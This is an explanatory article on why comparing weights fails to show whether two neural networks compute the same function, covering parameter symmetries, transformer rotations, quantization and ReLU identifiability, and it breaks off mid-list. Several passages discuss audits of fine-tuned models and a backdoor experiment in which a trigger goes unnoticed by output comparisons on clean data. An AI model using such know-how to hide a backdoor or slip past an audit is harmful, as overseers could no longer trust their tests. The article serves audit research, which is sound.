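# Why Comparing Weights Does Not Show Whether Two Neural Networks Compute the Same Thing

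## What does it mean for two networks to compute the same thing?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The function it computes depends on its weights, which are stored numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of them. If two networks have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of parts, they differ only in their weights. Even then, comparing weights is an unreliable way to tell whether the networks compute the same function, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function, and networks with almost identical weights can behave differently.

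This becomes a practical problem when someone changes a model that has already been tested. Suppose a company tests how a language model handles dangerous requests, then fine-tunes it on medical text. Fine-tuning means training a model further from its existing weights, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The company now needs to know whether the earlier test results still describe the new model.

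A base model's safety results may not hold after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal or coding data can leave a model complying with requests that its base model refused. The size and even the direction of the effect vary. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3-8B did worse than its base on every safety-relevant dimension measured, but this is only one pair of models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference. The medical model had fewer safety violations in only seven of the pairs. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while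 Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. So knowing that a model was fine-tuned on medicine is not enough to tell whether its base model's results overstate or understate its safety.

Sometimes a model changes without any action by the organisation that relies on it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a September 2025 audit that asked four language models whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, two of the models were out of service and a third was no longer available through the same route. OpenAI still served the fourth, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name. Although the prompts were identical byte for byte, the model's pattern of bias had shifted significantly, and the advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini could not determine what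 had caused the shift. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools let an employer rely on a bias audit for up to a year.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines under which a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines are not legally binding, and most fine-tuning falls below this threshold, however much it changes the model's outputs.

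EU law requires some providers to declare a system's accuracy. For a system that its owner retrains regularly, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) treats this accuracy as a property of the training recipe, because one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) does not describe the next version. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) offers a sensible default for updates in general: task definitions and scoring procedures can often carry over, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the tested build changes materially. Whether a change is material depends on what "the same" means.

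### A network small enough to check by hand

The simplest useful network has one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b is a list of further weights called biases. Multiplying W₁ by x and adding b gives one weighted sum for each hidden unit. The function σ then acts on each sum separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The results are the hidden units' activations, which W₂ combines into the output. A deep network repeats this pattern, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as its activations over a whole set of inputs.

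Network A receives two numbers, u and v, and returns the larger. Its three hidden units compute u, −u and v − u, then apply ReLU. The rows of W₁ are therefore (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the biases are zero. The output is the first activation minus the second plus the third, so W₂ is (1, −1, 1). The first activation minus the second equals u, whether u is positive or negative, and the third adds v − u when v is larger. For the input (3, 5), the sums before ReLU are 3, −3 and 2, the activations are 3, 0 and 2, and the output is 3 − 0 + 2 = 5.

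Network B's hidden units compute v, −v and u − v, and its W₂ is the same as A's. For the input (3, 5), its activations are 5, 0 and 0, and its output is again 5. The two networks give the same output for every pair of numbers. Cosine, a common weight-space comparison, ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Between the first layers of A and B, it is −0.5.

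### Four meanings of "the same"

By the strictest standard based on outputs, A and B compute the same thing when f(x) = g(x) for every input x. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) uses the term functional equivalence for two settings of the weights that meet this standard. Any finding about the outputs of one network then holds for the other, even on inputs that nobody tried. For example, if A has no backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input), neither does B.

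What counts as "every input" depends on what the network can receive. A text-only language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and uses a stored table to turn each token into a fixed vector. Two models that agree on every sequence of tokens are interchangeable for anyone who sends them text, even if they would disagree on real-valued vectors that no token produces. There are still far too many sequences to check one by one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of only ten tokens.

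Hardware also makes strict equality hard to apply to running networks. Servers process requests in batches, and how they group the requests slightly changes the rounding in low-precision arithmetic. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found that regrouping the requests to an unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of its replies in open-ended chat. Strict equality therefore describes the mathematical function. Anyone who compares two running systems by their outputs first needs to know how often one system gives different outputs for the same input.

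A second meaning allows a small error. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) starts with an engineer who validates a network, prunes it (deletes some of its weights to make it smaller), perhaps retrains it, and wants proof that the new version behaves like the old. Two networks f and g are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if the distance between f(x) and g(x) is less than ε for every x in X. Strictly equal networks are ε-equivalent on any set of inputs for any ε above zero, but ε-equivalent networks need not be strictly equal. For example, changing the last weight of network A from 1 to 1.01 changes the output by one hundredth of the amount by which v exceeds u. If both inputs lie between 0 and 5, the error is at most 0.05, so the two versions are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.1. They are not ε-equivalent for that ε on a set that includes inputs where v exceeds u by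 1,000, because the error there is 10.

Even inside the region, a small numerical difference can change a classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier gives one class a score of 0.500 and another 0.490, and an updated version gives them 0.495 and 0.496. Both scores changed by less than 0.01, but the classifier now chooses the second class. Teuber and colleagues use a separate definition for classifiers, top-1 equivalence, which requires the same highest-scoring class for every x in X and ignores the size of the scores. Tolerances also accumulate. If each of ten successive updates stays within ε of the version before it, the last can differ by almost 10ε from the version the auditor examined.

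Most testing in practice concerns a third meaning, sameness over a distribution of inputs. Testers draw requests from some source, such as a benchmark or last month's traffic, and count how often the two models give different answers. Strictly equal networks agree perfectly on any source, but perfect agreement on one source guarantees very little about other inputs. For example, if the third hidden unit is deleted from network A, the network always returns u. If the traffic contains only pairs in which u is at least as large as v, the damaged network agrees with the original on every request, even though it is wrong on every pair where v is larger. A backdoored model can likewise match the original on ordinary traffic, which does not contain the trigger. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models may agree on a set of inputs merely because the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs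 tend to bring out the differences.

Equal accuracy is an even weaker standard of sameness. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned a Qwen model on medicine and counted how many of its answers changed on multiple-choice questions outside the intended area. Accuracy on those questions rose by only 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9% of the answers changed. 7.7% switched between right and wrong, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. Comparing only the two accuracy figures would miss nearly all of these changes. Because fine-tuning is meant to change some behaviour, Usama and Qadir have the developer declare, before training, the region in which the update should do so, and they measure sameness only outside it.

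The fourth meaning is sameness of mechanism, the internal steps by which a network produces its output. Networks A and B give identical outputs, but A starts from u and adds what is missing, whereas B starts from v. If we silence the third hidden unit in each and input (3, 5), A returns 3 instead of 5, while B still returns 5. A researcher who learned from A that the third unit signals that v is larger would be wrong about B. Identical outputs therefore do not guarantee that a finding about the inside of one network holds for the other.

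This meaning is also the hardest to define, and computer scientists had already met the difficulty with ordinary programs. Mergesort and quicksort compute the same function, since both put any list in order. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) counts them as different algorithms but concedes that deciding when two programs are essentially the same is partly subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich go further in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), arguing that no precise relation between programs captures the idea of "the same algorithm".

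Blass and colleagues give the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are two algorithms or one. But on a Turing machine, a minimal theoretical computer, with each number stored as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the versions disappears. Whether the steps are the same therefore depends on how finely one describes them. Blass and colleagues also describe pairs of quite different algorithms connected by a chain of tiny modifications, none of which clearly turns one algorithm into another. Fine-tuning can raise the same problem because it changes the weights in many small steps.

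*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that two interpretations (accounts of the steps that a network carries out) are equivalent if and only if their implementations are equivalent. One interpretation can have many implementations with different weights. This definition makes the question precise, but only after someone has fixed how an interpretation relates to the parts of the network. The disagreement over Euclid's method began with how to fix that relation.

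### What a good measure would need

Given these difficulties, what should a numerical score of similarity look like? Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, ask for three properties:

- **Independence from a dataset.** The score should depend on the models and not on which inputs someone happened to sample.
- **Invariance to symmetries.** A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output unchanged for every input, such as listing the hidden units in a different order. Such a change should not affect the score.
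- **Feasible computation.** The calculation should remain practical for the largest networks. Random sampling does poorly by this standard, because halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

They think no measure can have all three for today's standard architectures. Their own proposal, tensor similarity, has all three only for networks with a modified architecture. Researchers comparing other networks have to choose which of the three to give up.

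Comparing weights takes little compute and needs no data, but reordering the hidden units changes the score even though the network still computes the same function. Comparing outputs avoids that problem, but the result depends on the dataset. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show how much this dependence can matter. They trained a small network to read digits in photographs of house numbers, then planted a backdoor by stamping a patch on a tenth of the training images and labelling those images "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared copies of the network saved before and after the backdoor was planted, measuring how much more similar copies from the same stage were than copies from different stages. On clean images, the gap in output similarity was only 0.09. On images with the trigger it was 0.62, but an auditor can run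 that test only if they already know the trigger. The gap in cosine similarity between the weights was 0.15, which is a weak signal and doesn't show which output had changed.

Other methods look inside the network or try to avoid sampling. Comparing internal activations can reveal differences that don't appear in the outputs, as with the activations (3, 0, 2) and (5, 0, 0) in networks A and B, but the result depends on the chosen inputs and on how each network's computation is divided among its layers. Model stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer and measures how well the combined network performs, so it needs data both to train that layer and to test the result. Formal proof can cover every input in a region without sampling any, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.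 Of these approaches, only the study of mechanisms directly addresses the fourth meaning of sameness, and its users must first decide how detailed a description of the steps they want.

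## How can very different weights give exactly the same function?

Reordering the hidden units is only one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, cover all of them with one definition. Write θ for the full list of a network's weights and f(θ, x) for its output on the input x. A rule φ that turns one list of weights into another is a parameter symmetry if

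f(φ(θ), x) = f(θ, x) for every input x and every list of weights θ

A symmetry has to satisfy the equation for every θ, so it depends on the architecture and not on what the network has learned. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. Its definition also requires that each change has an inverse and that applying two in a row gives another symmetry. Every network therefore belongs to a family of networks that have different weights and the same function. The survey also describes weaker symmetries, such as changes that preserve the outputs only on one batch of data.

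### One hidden layer

Take again the network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b), and write z for the sums W₁x + b that go into σ. Suppose two invertible matrices G and H satisfy σ(Gz) = Hσ(z) for every z. (A matrix is invertible if another matrix, its inverse, cancels it.) Now replace W₁ with GW₁, b with Gb and W₂ with W₂H⁻¹. The new network computes

W₂H⁻¹σ(GW₁x + Gb) = W₂H⁻¹Hσ(W₁x + b) = W₂σ(W₁x + b)

which is the original function. To find a layer's symmetries, one looks for the matrices that pass through σ in this way. The common cases are:

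| Function σ | Identity | Incoming weights and biases | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function that acts on each unit separately and in the same way | σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), where P reorders the units | Reorder | Reorder to match |
| ReLU | ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for c > 0 | Multiply by c | Divide by c |
| tanh | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | Flip the signs | Flip the signs |
| None (two linear layers in a row) | Any invertible G | Multiply by G | Multiply by G⁻¹ |

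In nearly every network in use, you can reorder the units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function. A layer with h units has h! possible orders, so even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent versions.

Rescaling gives infinitely many versions, because c can be any positive number and each unit can have its own. Negative factors don't work for ReLU. If z = 3 and c = −1, then ReLU(cz) = ReLU(−3) = 0, but c · ReLU(z) = −3. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, allows a change of sign but no other rescaling. A tanh layer with h units therefore has 2^h patterns of signs for each of its h! orders.

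Two linear layers in a row have the most freedom, since we can choose all h² entries of G. Although one matrix could replace such a pair, attention layers contain them, and so does LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that stores the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. Two LoRA files can hold completely different numbers and still apply the same update. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the individual parts of such a file mean little, because an update with at least two components can be rewritten so that deleting the first has an arbitrarily large effect, while the complete update stays the same.

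Some symmetries need no compensating change in another layer. Zhao and colleagues give the example of softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same vector to every class's row in the last weight matrix changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This counts as a symmetry if the network's output is taken to be the probabilities, but not if it is taken to be the scores, because they change.

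Each layer of a deep network has its own symmetries. The choices made in one layer don't restrict the choices in another, so the total number of equivalent versions of the network is the product of the numbers for each layer.

### Three small networks

The following networks take a single number x and have two hidden units each. (They replace the networks A and B used earlier, which returned the larger of two numbers.)

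Network A: f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x)

To build network B, double the incoming weight and bias of A's first unit and halve its outgoing weight, which turns 2·ReLU(x) into 1·ReLU(2x). Then triple the incoming weight and bias of the second unit and divide its outgoing weight by three, which turns 3·ReLU(1 − x) into 1·ReLU(3 − 3x). Finally, swap the two units:

Network B: f(x) = 1·ReLU(3 − 3x) + 1·ReLU(2x)

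Every step was a symmetry, so A and B give the same output for every x. For example, at x = 0.5 network A gives 1 + 1.5 and network B gives 1.5 + 1, and both equal 2.5.

Network C is a copy of A in which the first unit's incoming weight has the opposite sign:

Network C: f(x) = 2·ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x)

To compare the weights, list each network's two incoming weights, then its two biases, then its two outgoing weights.

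| Network | Weights | Cosine with A | Distance from A | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | (−3, 2, 3, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 6.3 | 4 |
| C | (−1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3) | 0.875 | 2 | 0 |

The cosine between A and B is zero because the products of matching entries, −3, −2, 0, 0, 2 and 3, add up to zero. The squared differences add up to 40, so the distance is about 6.3. Between A and C, the products add up to 14, and both lists have Euclidean length 4, so the cosine is 14/16.

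Both measures rank the networks in the wrong order. Any cut-off loose enough to accept B as a match for A also accepts C, even though A and C compute quite different functions. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the outputs of A and C differ by 2x, so they agree only at x = 0 and differ more the further x is from 0.

Either symmetry alone can make the comparison fail. Swapping A's units without rescaling gives the list (−1, 1, 1, 0, 3, 2), whose cosine with A is 0.625 and whose distance from A is about 3.5. This reordering looks less like A than C does. Rescaling alone can make the distance arbitrarily large. If the first unit's incoming weight is 1,000 and its outgoing weight is 0.002, the network still computes the same function as A, but its distance from A is about 999.

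### Inside a transformer's layers

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Its layers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back to it. The formulas below use row vectors, as most work on transformers does, so a weight matrix now stands to the right of the vector it multiplies.

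An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The head mixes the values in those proportions. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the mixture into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

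An attention layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their order makes no difference. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the number of heads can also vary. Two copies of a head, one with W_O scaled to 30% of the original and the other to 70%, together contribute exactly what the single head did.

Each head also contains two pairs of linear maps with nothing nonlinear between them. For two tokens with vectors x and y, the score is

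(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ

where ᵀ marks the transpose, which exchanges rows and columns. Only the product W_QW_Kᵀ affects the score. If one replaces W_Q with W_QG and W_K with W_K(G⁻¹)ᵀ, the product becomes W_QGG⁻¹W_Kᵀ, and G cancels. The simplest case is to make every query ten times longer and every key ten times shorter. The values and the output matrix work the same way, because the head's contribution depends only on the product W_VW_O. If queries, keys and values have 128 coordinates each, then G has 16,384 entries for the first pair, and a separate matrix has another 16,384 for the second.

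Many current models have less freedom than this because they use rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens by rotating their queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions. This puts a rotation R between the query and key matrices, so the product becomes W_QGRG⁻¹W_Kᵀ, and G cancels only if GR = RG. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) work out which matrices satisfy this condition for every distance. The encoding splits the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, so G may only rotate and scale within each pair. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 128 in place of 16,384. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom because the encoding doesn't affect them. Older sinusoidal encodings don't reduce the query-key freedom either, since they add position information to the vectors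 before attention begins.

Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, removes more freedom because all the heads in a group share a key matrix and so must use the same G. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the count when a model uses both designs. A layer with 32 query heads of width 128, arranged in eight groups, has 1,024 free numbers in its query-key weights, compared with 524,288 if it used neither. Both designs still allow simple rescaling, so comparing weights remains unreliable.

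A feed-forward layer resembles the small networks above. One can reorder its hidden units freely, but most language models use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, which do not allow rescaling in general. Models such as Llama and Qwen regain that freedom through a gate. Their feed-forward layers compute

(SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The factor xW_up never passes through SiLU. One can therefore multiply a unit's weights in W_up by any non-zero number and divide its weights in W_down by the same number. As Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, notes, the number may be negative, so gated layers allow sign flips that ungated ones do not.

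### Rotating the residual stream

The symmetries so far act inside one layer, but another acts on the whole model by rotating the axes of the residual stream. Theus and colleagues credit this observation to the developers of SliceGPT, a compression method that rotates a transformer's internal vectors and then deletes some of their coordinates.

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. It preserves the length of every vector, and its transpose cancels it, so QQᵀ = I. Suppose the residual stream carries hQ wherever it used to carry h. The rest of the model then needs these adjustments:

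- **Matrices that read from the stream**, such as W_Q, W_K, W_V and the first matrices of a feed-forward layer, change from W to QᵀW. They still produce the same result as before, because hQQᵀW = hW.
- **Matrices that write to the stream**, such as W_O and W_down, change from W to WQ. If a layer also adds a bias to the stream, Q must multiply that bias too.
- **The first and last matrices of the model** follow the same rules. The table that turns tokens into vectors writes to the stream, and the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token reads from it.

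A layer that added uW to the stream now adds uWQ, so the new total is hQ + uWQ = (h + uW)Q. The stream therefore stays rotated by the same Q from the first layer to the last. Sweeney proves that the queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations inside the layers are identical in the two versions.

One step remains. Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalizes the vector to keep its size under control. Llama, Qwen and many other models use RMSNorm, which first divides h by its root mean square

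r(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

where d is the number of coordinates. (Real models add a tiny constant under the root, which affects nothing here.) RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, γ₁ to γ_d.

Without the gains, rotation causes no trouble. It preserves the sum of squares, so r(hQ) = r(h), and therefore

RMSNorm(hQ) = hQ/r(h) = RMSNorm(h)Q

For example, a rotation that takes (3, 4) to (5, 0) leaves the sum of squares at 25, so normalizing and then rotating gives the same vector as rotating and then normalizing.

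This no longer holds once the gains are applied. Suppose the gains are 1 and 2. We can ignore the division by r(h) because it is the same in both cases. Applying the gains to (3, 4) gives (3, 8), which the rotation takes to (8.2, 2.4). Rotating first gives (5, 0), which the gains leave unchanged, so the layer would receive a different vector.

The solution is to fold the gains into the matrices that multiply the normalized vector. Let diag(γ) be the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The layer computes (h/r(h))·diag(γ)·W, so replacing W with diag(γ)W and setting every gain to 1 leaves the function unchanged. Any rotation Q of h can then be undone in the new matrix. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) combines the two steps by replacing each W with Qᵀdiag(γ)W.

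What if the gains stay where they are? The rotated model could still have new gains γ′, as long as applying γ and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then applying γ′. In symbols, diag(γ)Q = Q·diag(γ′). Comparing the entries in row i and column j gives

γᵢQᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼγ′ⱼ

So γ′ⱼ must equal γᵢ wherever Qᵢⱼ is not zero. If all the original gains differ, each column of Q can have only one non-zero entry, because γ′ⱼ cannot equal two different numbers. Since Q is orthogonal, that entry must be 1 or −1. Q can therefore only reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs, which Sweeney calls a signed permutation. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs.

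There are 2^d·d! signed permutations of d coordinates, since the coordinates have d! orders and each coordinate can keep or flip its sign. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, this number has more than 14,000 digits.

The argument assumed that the gains differ, because a rotation could mix two coordinates with equal gains. But a transformer normalizes the stream many times, with separate gains each time, so the two coordinates would need equal gains at every step. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models. Single normalization steps had many ties, involving up to 345 coordinates, but no pair had equal gains at every step.

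Models that use LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and BERT, have fewer symmetries in their stored form, because LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates before it rescales them. Flipping only some of the signs therefore changes the function. For example, subtracting the average from (3, 4) gives (−0.5, 0.5), but subtracting it from (−3, 4) gives (−3.5, 3.5), which is not the first result with one sign flipped. Reordering the coordinates still preserves the function, because the average stays the same. Flipping every sign also preserves it, because the average changes sign too, provided that the LayerNorm biases are flipped as well. This leaves 2·d! symmetries for d coordinates.

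LayerNorm models can also gain the larger symmetry. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so we can fold it into the matrices that write to the stream, just as we fold the gains into the matrices that read from it. Theus and colleagues use this to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm without gains, which allows any rotation. A model's symmetries therefore depend partly on the form in which it is stored.

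### Tests on real models

These equations are exact, but computers round numbers, so the outputs can differ slightly in practice. Sweeney measured this effect by applying random signed permutations to five public models that use RMSNorm or an equivalent, and random plain permutations to two that use LayerNorm. Sweeney ran each model before and after the change on five short prompts, or five random images for the vision model, and recorded the largest difference in any logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible output. The largest difference for any model was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, for Llama-2-7B-chat. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by about 10⁻⁴ or less, and the vision model by 4 × 10⁻⁶.

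As a control, Sweeney flipped signs separately in GPT-2, which does not preserve the function of a model with LayerNorm, and the logits changed by up to 105.8. A second control used TinyLlama, a small RMSNorm model. Sweeney added extra biases to two of its layer outputs, then applied a signed permutation to everything except those biases. A signed permutation preserves the function of an RMSNorm model when applied in full, but leaving out the biases produced an error of 10.1. Five prompts are enough because a proof already covers every input, and the test only has to confirm that the software applies the change correctly and that rounding errors stay small.

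The outputs agree, but anything that refers to a coordinate by number stops being valid. Coordinate 17 in one version may be coordinate 203 with its sign reversed in the other. Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter that made Qwen2.5-1.5B 94.5% accurate at judging the sentiment of film reviews, then applied a signed permutation to the base model. Applying the same signed permutation to the adapter gave 94.4% accuracy. When Sweeney reordered the adapter's coordinates correctly but left out the sign flips, accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the same as without the adapter.

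Sweeney found the same pattern with steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour, such as refusing requests. In a chat version of TinyLlama, correctly converted vectors had the same effect as the originals to within 10⁻⁴, but the ten largest coordinates before and after conversion had almost no overlap. So an auditor's finding that a particular coordinate is involved in refusals applies to another version of the same function only after someone converts the coordinate.

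### Symmetries in ordinary engineering

These changes can occur without any intent to disguise a model. Engineers use them to make models cheaper to run, most often to prepare for quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If one entry in a group is far larger than the rest, those 16 values have to cover a wide range, so the small entries are rounded coarsely. Rotation can spread the large entry across the group. For example, a suitable rotation turns (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same length and no outlier.

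QuaRot applies this idea to whole language models. It folds the gains into the neighbouring matrices, rotates the residual stream with a partly random matrix, and then rounds the numbers to 4 bits. Ashkboos and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of its performance on tasks it did without being shown examples. The loss comes from the rounding, since the rotation does not change the output at full precision.

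Comparing weights would make the rotation look like a larger change than the rounding, even though only the rounding changes the function. For a fully random rotation of 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between a reading matrix before and after rotation is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so the two matrices look unrelated. Rounding moves each weight only to a nearby value.

Some rotations in QuaRot are not parameter symmetries. Inside a feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function and the gate prevent the weights from absorbing a full rotation, so QuaRot adds an operation that the model carries out each time it runs. Rotary position encoding causes the same problem for queries and keys. The method in *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns its rotations but leaves the query-key weights alone, because the few rotations still available there would do little to remove outliers.

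Standard tools now include such methods. *LLM Compressor 0.7.0 release recap* (Sikka, Sayers and colleagues, 2025) announced that Red Hat's compression software could insert rotations into a model. Meta has released quantized Llama models that use learned rotations, according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Rescaling is common too. Kim lists a method that evens out weight ranges in adjacent layers and another, SmoothQuant, that shifts large values from activations into weights.

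Rescaling weights can change which parts of a model engineers delete, even when it preserves the function. Some compression methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each weight, to decide which attention heads to delete. Multiplying a weight by c divides its gradient by c, because a change of a given size now has 1/c times the effect. Kim proves that where each head can be rescaled separately, the factors can be chosen to produce any ranking of the heads without changing any output. The scales are somewhat arbitrary even in models that nobody has deliberately rescaled. In all eight public models that Kim examined, the paired matrices already differed in size.

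In one test, Kim took a sentiment classifier based on the language model ELECTRA and made a rescaled version with identical predictions. Kim then used a standard gradient ranking to choose 22 heads to delete from each version, and the two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model was still 94.84% accurate, while the other scored 50.92%, about what guessing would achieve. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests. Kim also ranked the heads by how much the model's outputs changed when each head was removed, and that method selected the same heads in both versions every time.

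## Do the known symmetries explain every case of equal function?

Applying a symmetry to a network never changes its function. It is less certain whether a symmetry always connects two networks that compute the same function. If it did, an exhaustive search for a symmetry would settle whether two networks compute the same function.

For a fixed architecture, the fibre of a function is the set of all weights that produce it. A symmetry turns one member of a fibre into another. Zhao and colleagues call a group of symmetries complete if, in every fibre, it can turn any member into any other. A single ReLU network is identifiable if every network with the same architecture and function differs from it only by reordering units and rescaling them by positive factors.

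For tanh networks, the standard symmetries are reordering and sign flips, and they explain nearly every case of equal function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that these symmetries connect any two tanh networks that have one hidden layer and compute the same function, if both are minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes that function. According to Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Charles Fefferman's 1994 result for deep tanh networks shows that the function determines even the number of layers and units, under a few generic conditions. Generic conditions exclude only exact coincidences among the weights, which have zero probability when the weights are random.

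This question is harder to answer for ReLU networks. A tanh unit's output changes whenever its input does, but a ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, and those zeros carry no information about its weights.

### Recovering ReLU weights from the function

Even so, a ReLU network's function often determines its weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to recover weights by querying a network to find the inputs at which its units switch on or off. The network is linear between these switches, so its input space divides into linear regions. Each unit contributes a boundary, the set of inputs where the sum going into its ReLU is zero.

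Take a network with inputs x and y whose first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y). Their boundaries are the straight lines x = 0 and y = 0. Suppose one unit in the second layer computes

ReLU(2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 4)

Its boundary is the horizontal line y = 4 where x is negative. At x = 0 the first unit switches on, and the boundary turns to follow 2x + y = 4. At y = 0 the other first-layer unit switches off, and the boundary becomes the vertical line x = 2. The slope of the middle piece, −2, gives the ratio of the unit's two incoming weights. Only the ratio matters, because rescaling can change the weights' overall size.

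The method of Rolnick and Körding uses this geometry in four steps:

1. Query the network along many long line segments and use a binary search to find the points where the slope of the output changes.
2. Around each point, find nearby boundary points and fit a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs) through them.
3. Test whether the network also has a boundary far away on the same hyperplane. If so, the boundary is straight and belongs to a first-layer unit, whose weights and bias are the coefficients of the hyperplane's equation, up to a constant factor.
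4. Follow the remaining boundaries to the places where they cross earlier ones, and calculate the weights between the two units from the size of the bend.

In experiments, Rolnick and Körding reconstructed the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

Their theorem requires the network's linear function to change at every boundary, which fails if, for example, every unit in a later layer is off on both sides. It also requires the boundaries of any two connected units to cross, since otherwise there is no bend to measure. Finally, it excludes a zero-volume set of networks.

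Some ReLU networks are identifiable, meaning that their function determines their weights up to the known symmetries. Phuong and Lampert (2020) showed that such networks exist in architectures where no layer is wider than the one before, although they compared such a network only with others that meet a generic condition. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, treated architectures where no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed both restrictions. They showed that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some identifiable network exists and stays identifiable under any small enough change to its weights. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, and many settings of the weights within one architecture can still fail to be identifiable.

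### Equal functions that no standard symmetry connects

The simplest failures involve units that do no work or share it:

- **Dead units.** The unit ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x if a = 0 and b = 0, and also if a = 0 and b = −1. No rescaling turns (0, 0) into (0, −1).
- **Zero outgoing weights.** Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, point out that if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any value.
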